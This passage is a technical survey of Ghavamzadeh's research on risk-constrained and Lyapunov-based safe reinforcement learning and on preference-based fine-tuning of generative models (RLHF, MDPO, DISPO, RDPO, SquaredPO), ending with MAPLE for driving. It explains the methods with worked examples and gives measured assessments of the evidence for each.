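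Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, looked for the policy with the lowest average cost among those whose CVaR stays below a limit. They used the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty:

average cost + λ × (CVaR − limit)

The learner runs its policy, estimates the gradient of this sum, and changes the policy and ν to reduce the sum. It raises the penalty rate λ when the CVaR is above the limit and lowers λ, though never below zero, when the CVaR is under the limit.

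With a limit of 10, the sum for the risky policy is 2.95 + 30λ, and for the steady one it is 4 − 6λ. The steady policy has the lower sum once λ exceeds about 0.03. But its CVaR is well under the limit, so λ falls until the risky policy has the lower sum again. A learner with only these two policies would keep switching between them. The algorithms in the paper change policies gradually and update the policy and λ at different speeds, which helps them settle.

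Some versions also add the total cost so far to the state, because the best next action may depend on it. A learner that has used most of its allowance should take fewer risks than one that has used none.

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithms on a problem of deciding when to stop and on a realistic simulation of personalized advertising. In the advertising problem, they report, the algorithms with a CVaR limit kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target. This is evidence that the method can work in a plausible business setting, but the convergence proof guarantees only that the policy eventually becomes locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. A very different policy might be much better. The proof also does not guarantee that the policies used during training respect the limit, so a company that trained this way on real customers could break its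 own limit many times before the algorithm settled.

Ghavamzadeh later returned to value at risk, which is a quantile of the distribution of outcomes. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2025) makes a quantile the objective and replaces policy gradients with Q-learning.

### Cost limits that hold during training

In a constrained MDP, the learner must keep the expected total of a separate cost below a limit while it pursues its main goal. Such a limit doesn't rule out rare disasters. A policy with a cost of 40 in one run out of 20, and an average cost of 1 in the others, would satisfy a limit of 3 because its overall average is 2.95. But limits on expected totals suit many engineering problems, such as limiting how long a data centre runs too hot.

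The Lagrangian method can handle these limits too, but it has the same weakness during training. At DeepMind, Chow, Nachum and colleagues developed a method that starts from a policy known to satisfy the limit and keeps every later policy within it (*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The method uses a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory, to assign each state a number that acts as a budget for the cost still to come.

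Suppose a robot may touch obstacles five times per trip on average, and under its current policy it touches them three times. If a trip takes 20 steps on average, the method can spread the two spare touches across the trip, allowing an extra 0.1 per step. The budget L(x) in state x is then the expected number of touches from x onward under the current policy, plus 0.1 for each expected remaining step. At the start, L(x) is 3 + 2 = 5, which equals the limit.

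A new policy π must satisfy one condition in every state:

d(x) + Σ π(a|x) P(x′|x, a) L(x′) ≤ L(x)

where d(x) is the cost in the current state and the sum covers all actions and next states. In words, the cost now plus the expected budget in the next state may not exceed the present budget. Added up over a whole trip, the budgets in between cancel, so the expected total cost cannot exceed the budget at the start.

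Suppose the robot is in a free square, where d is 0. A detour leads to a square with a budget of 1, and a shortcut leads to one with a budget of 3. The current policy always takes the detour, so the budget here is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If the new policy takes the shortcut with probability p, the condition is 1 + 2p ≤ 1.1, so p can be at most 5%. The algorithm finds the best policy that meets all these conditions, makes it the new starting point, and recalculates the budgets.

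If the MDP is known, each new policy respects the limit and performs at least as well on the main goal as the one before. The proof that the method finds the best possible policy requires the starting policy to be close to it already, which is hard to check because the best policy is unknown in advance.

They compared the method with Lagrangian and other algorithms on a 25 × 25 grid, where a robot had to reach a goal in as few moves as possible while touching obstacles at most five times on average. The robot went in a random direction in 5% of moves. When the grid was known, the main Lyapunov algorithm stayed within the limit and performed well at every density of obstacles. The Lagrangian algorithm found nearly optimal policies in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. Two older methods that replace the limit with a stricter one stayed safe but hardly improved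 on the starting policy.

The algorithms then had to learn the grid from experience, in some cases from images, with neural networks in place of tables. The Lyapunov algorithms stayed within the limit once they found a safe policy. The Lagrangian algorithms often earned less reward and broke the limit more often during training, despite an extensive search for a good λ.

These learning results are encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover them. The theory requires a safe starting policy, whereas the learners started from random policies to make the task harder. The theory also assumes exact values, which neural networks do not provide. Chow listed this as a limitation in his slides, along with the narrow conditions for optimality. A robot that must never violate a safety constraint would therefore need other protection as well.

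The first Lyapunov algorithms were also hard to apply to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, because they use value functions to choose from a fixed set of actions. Chow, Ofir Nachum, Aleksandra Faust and Ghavamzadeh adapted the method to policy gradients in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), which won that year's workshop prize. One test problem in Chow's slides is a simulated running robot that becomes unstable at high speed. The learner has to make it run while limiting the total amount by which its joint forces exceed a threshold.

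## Training generative models: Google, Amazon and Qualcomm

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Nobody can write a formula for its reward, as an engineer can for a factory, because the quality of an answer is mostly a matter of judgement. Much of Ghavamzadeh's work on generative models therefore deals with how to turn people's judgements into a reward, and how far to change a model to increase that reward.

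### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RL from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Second, developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They usually assume that people prefer y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

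so an answer that scores 1 higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%. Third, they use RL to raise the score while keeping the model π close to a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before this step. They look for the π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only approximate, especially for answers unlike those people have compared. The comparisons are also noisy. In its technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence, Apple (2025) found that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of its preference data.

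The exact solution to this problem multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The optimal model gives the better answer a probability of 73% when β = 1 and more than 99% when β = 0.2.

### Mirror descent and Apple's models

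Ghavamzadeh had worked on a similar penalty before he turned to language models. Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, presented an algorithm (MDPO) for ordinary RL problems such as controlling simulated robots. Manan Tomar did the work during a residency at Facebook AI Research, and Ghavamzadeh had moved to Google by the time the paper came out. In each round, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes

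average of A(s, a) − (1/t) × KL(π ‖ π_old)

where A(s, a), the advantage, is how much better action a is than the old policy's average in state s, and t sets the size of the step.

The method here penalizes distance from the previous policy, whereas RLHF penalizes distance from a fixed reference. Each step is limited, but the policy can end up far from where it started. In the example with two answers, exact updates with t = 1 would raise the probability of the better answer from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95%, while RLHF with β = 1 stops at 73%.

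With a neural network, the algorithm can't solve for the best policy exactly, so it takes several gradient steps in each round. With only one step, the penalty would have no effect, because its gradient is zero at the old policy, and the result would be an ordinary policy gradient update. Two popular algorithms limit their steps differently. TRPO checks the divergence after each update and shortens the step if it is too large. PPO ignores further gains from an action once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio, which makes large changes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

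Tomar and colleagues found that MDPO matched or beat both on a set of simulated control tasks. This is good evidence that a simple penalty can replace TRPO's strict check. However, the convergence proofs that motivated the method apply to tables of values, not to the neural networks used in these experiments.

On his homepage, Ghavamzadeh writes that Apple used MDPO "as the main RLHF algorithm" for its foundation models. This is largely right for the 2024 models. When Apple introduced them, it described an RLHF algorithm "with mirror descent policy optimization and a leave-one-out advantage estimator", alongside a separate method that fine-tunes the model on selected answers. The MDPO update is therefore one of the algorithm's two main parts. The other, the leave-one-out estimator, takes several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If four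 answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4.

Apple reports that it "continued to use" REINFORCE Leave-One-Out as its main RLHF algorithm for the 2025 models, which suggests that the method hadn't changed much. Its account of RLHF doesn't mention mirror descent, so it is unclear whether the MDPO update was still part of the method.

### Image generators as decision problems

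At Google, Ghavamzadeh also applied RL to dialogue and recommendations, and in 2023 he worked on image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image appears. An ordinary policy gradient would require the probability that the model produces a given final image. This is hard to calculate, but the probability of each step is easy to calculate because the step is a draw from a normal distribution.

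*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses this to treat image generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when a reward model trained on human judgements scores the finished image. The learner can then adjust every step by policy gradient. A KL penalty at each step discourages departures from the original model. The sum of these penalties is at least as large as the divergence between the two models' final images, so keeping the sum small also keeps the final images close to the original model's.

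The main alternative was supervised fine-tuning, which generates images with the original model, scores them once and trains the model to favour those with high scores. Fan and colleagues found that RL generally produced higher-quality images that matched their prompts better. One likely reason is that RL trains on new images as the model changes, while supervised fine-tuning uses only the original model's images. The 2023 comparison used the image generators of that time, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

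### Amazon: Nova and mathematical reasoning

Ghavamzadeh states on his homepage that he served as science lead for the Nova models, which Amazon released in December 2024, but he does not describe the role there. His papers show more of the technical work.

*DISPO*, the February 2026 paper from Amazon, deals with mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, so no reward model is needed. The learner samples a group of answers to each question and gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Every token in an answer is given that answer's advantage.

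Training is difficult because the model changes while it is still learning from answers it sampled earlier. If a token had a probability of 0.2 when the model sampled it and now has 0.3, the ratio of new to old probability is 1.5. DAPO, a descendant of PPO, stops learning from a token in a correct answer once this ratio passes 1.28. That keeps training stable but slow, partly because it discards unlikely words such as "but" and "since", which often open a new line of reasoning. CISPO, a rival method, limits the weight of such tokens without discarding them. Training is faster with CISPO, but the model's performance can suddenly collapse.

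CISPO uses the same limits for correct and incorrect answers. Karaman and colleagues separate them, which gives four limits:

| Token | Limit on its weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer, now more likely | At most 11 | A high limit encourages varied answers, but too much variety slowly lowers accuracy |
| In a correct answer, now less likely | At least 0.8 | A low limit concentrates the model on fewer words |
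| In an incorrect answer, now more likely | At most 101 | Capping the weight at 1 made the model repeat itself |
| In an incorrect answer, now less likely | At least 0 | Keeping the weight at 1 or more made answers shrink towards nothing |

Both collapses have the same cause. A gradient step has little effect on a token that is nearly certain, so correcting a confident mistake requires a large weight. That weight is far too large for a token that is already unlikely, because each step affects it strongly.

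Karaman and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that scored 3.96% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) before this training. DISPO raised its score to 61.04%, compared with 55.42% for CISPO and 50.21% for DAPO. Each figure is an average over 16 attempts. The exam has 30 problems, so DISPO's lead over CISPO is about 1.7 problems. Across three models and five benchmarks, DISPO had the best score in 14 of 15 cases, though some margins were below one percentage point.

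DISPO's consistent lead over DAPO is convincing. Its lead over CISPO is less convincing because CISPO's developers had not released their limits, so Karaman and colleagues had to choose their own, which left CISPO with almost no limit. They also warn that DISPO's accuracy might decline with longer training, which they lacked the computing power to test.

### Preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It turns the exact solution of the RLHF problem around, so that the reward is a function of the model's own probabilities:

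r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It would be hopeless to calculate, because it covers every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, this leaves the loss

−log σ(β × {log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]})

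Developers can minimize this directly on the comparisons, without fitting a reward model or generating new answers.

But the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. If the rejected answer's probability halves and the preferred one's stays the same, the gap is log 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred answer's probability also halves and the rejected one's falls to a quarter, the gap is still 0.69. Both probabilities often fall during training, a problem known as likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either.

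Two papers from February 2026, by which time Ghavamzadeh was at Qualcomm, offer different remedies.

#### Adding ratings

Viano and colleagues start from the fact that a comparison carries very little information. If both answers are excellent, the model should probably imitate both, and if both are terrible, it should avoid both, but the comparison looks the same in either case. They therefore add the rating gap, an estimate of how much better the preferred answer is. Their main method, RDPO, changes the expression inside σ to

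β × (gap between the logarithms) − (β/β₁) × (rating gap)

where a smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. With β₁ = 0.1, a pair with a rating gap of 1 needs a gap between the logarithms that is larger by 10 to reach the same loss as a pair with equal ratings. The model therefore separates a clear winner from a clear loser by much more than two answers of similar quality.

They prove that, with the right β₁, the error bound for RDPO depends on the smaller of DPO's error and the error in the ratings. Accurate ratings can therefore speed up learning, and bad ones need not make the bound worse than DPO's. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the σ formula, that rewards are bounded, and that the model can represent the ideal policy. The right β₁ depends on both errors, which a developer normally doesn't know.

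The experiments used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and ratings from a strong language model. On two benchmarks, a Claude model compared their answers with GPT-4's. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six experiments and came second or third in the rest. When Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO was almost unaffected with β₁ = 1/10 but quickly got worse with β₁ = 1/40, so trusting inaccurate ratings too much hurts performance. A variant, ML-RDPO, can also use pairs without ratings, and it beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

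These results are good evidence that using rating gaps improves answers overall, but weaker evidence about likelihood displacement, because the main experiments measure win rates. The method also requires a person or another model to produce the ratings.

#### Changing the penalty

Pipano and colleagues keep the ordinary comparisons but change the penalty. They write it as the sum of π_ref(y|x) × f(t) over all answers y, where t is the probability ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The KL penalty corresponds to f(t) = t log t, which is 0 at t = 1 but has its minimum, about −0.37, at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37. An answer's own term in the sum is therefore lowest when its probability is about 63% below its probability under π_ref.

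This is harmless if the sum covers every answer, because a fall in one probability forces others to rise and the total penalty can't go below zero. But DPO's loss contains only the answers in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that exactly the same loss results from a problem whose penalty leaves out all other answers. In that problem, the model can lower its penalty by moving probability to answers outside the dataset.

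Their main lemma assumes that the derivation of DPO still works for f and that f has a single lowest point, at a ratio c above 0 and no greater than 1. It also assumes that, for each prompt, at least one answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every answer in it. Under these assumptions, any optimal solution of the problem with the incomplete penalty gives each answer in the dataset at most c times its reference probability. For DPO, even the preferred answer gets at most 37% of its reference probability. The assumption about rewards is plausible because a dataset usually has only two answers per prompt, out of an enormous number of possible ones.

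SquaredPO instead uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. The lemma then caps answers at their original probability, so it no longer forces them below it, but it doesn't prevent them from falling. A minimum at 1 or above is necessary to avoid displacement, but Pipano and colleagues have not shown that it is sufficient. The lemma also applies only to optimal solutions, which training may never reach.

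The change in effect divides β in the loss by each answer's own probability ratio. If a preferred answer's probability halves, its β doubles, which should increase the penalty for a further fall.

They tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the original model:

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
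|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

The probability of preferred answers still fell under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the answers whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

SquaredPO is therefore much more robust to overtraining, but after one pass DPO was slightly ahead on the summaries, though not by a statistically significant margin, and marginally ahead on two general benchmarks. A developer who stops DPO early therefore loses little. SquaredPO's win rates stayed close to 50%, so in this test it mostly avoided making the model worse and hardly improved it. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so tuning might improve its results.

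### Qualcomm: driving in imagined traffic

With MAPLE, from May 2026, Ghavamzadeh returned to vehicles, this time with a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Such models usually learn by imitating recorded drives, in which the other cars can't react to what the learner does. A small error can then take the car into situations the recordings don't cover. RL would let the learner practise, but generating realistic camera images for every step takes a lot of computation.

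Yasarla and colleagues' model represents its own car and the surrounding traffic as short lists of numbers instead of images. It predicts those numbers one step ahead, then uses its predictions to predict the next step. In each simulated scene, eight different planners control some nearby vehicles, which react to the car, while the model predicts the movements of the rest. The model first learns to match recorded drives over eight such steps. RL then improves it by comparing several simulated versions of the same scene, much as DISPO compares several answers to the same question.

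The total reward has three parts. The first rewards long stretches without a collision and penalizes crashes. The second is calculated for each controlled vehicle, and rewards progress along its route and penalizes getting close to a collision. The third rewards differences between the planners, for example in how hard they accelerate or how late they change lanes, so that the car meets both cautious and aggressive drivers. Ghavamzadeh's earlier safety work set fixed safety limits, but here collisions are only one term in the total reward, so the method doesn't guarantee a maximum collision rate.

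They tested MAPLE on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in a driving simulator. Its driving score, which combines route completion with traffic violations, was 88.3, and it finished 70.5% of routes without failure. DiffRefiner, the strongest competitor, had a lower driving score (87.1) but finished more routes without failure (71.4%). MAPLE's best result relied on a steering controller from another system and extra training on the path of the road. Without them, its driving score was 85.2 and it finished 67.1% of routes without failure, behind DiffRefiner on both measures.

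The tests of individual components are stronger evidence for the method. The model scored 68.1 without imagined driving and 80.4 when it imagined only its own car's future. Adding reactive traffic with several planners raised the score to 83.4, and adding the reward for diversity raised it to 85.2. Most of the gain therefore came from practising several steps ahead, and a smaller part from the variety of other drivers.

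Yasarla and colleagues acknowledge that imagined traffic may be too inaccurate where precise physics matters and that they tested mainly on Bench2Drive. The training data and test routes come from the same simulator, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would drive on real roads.
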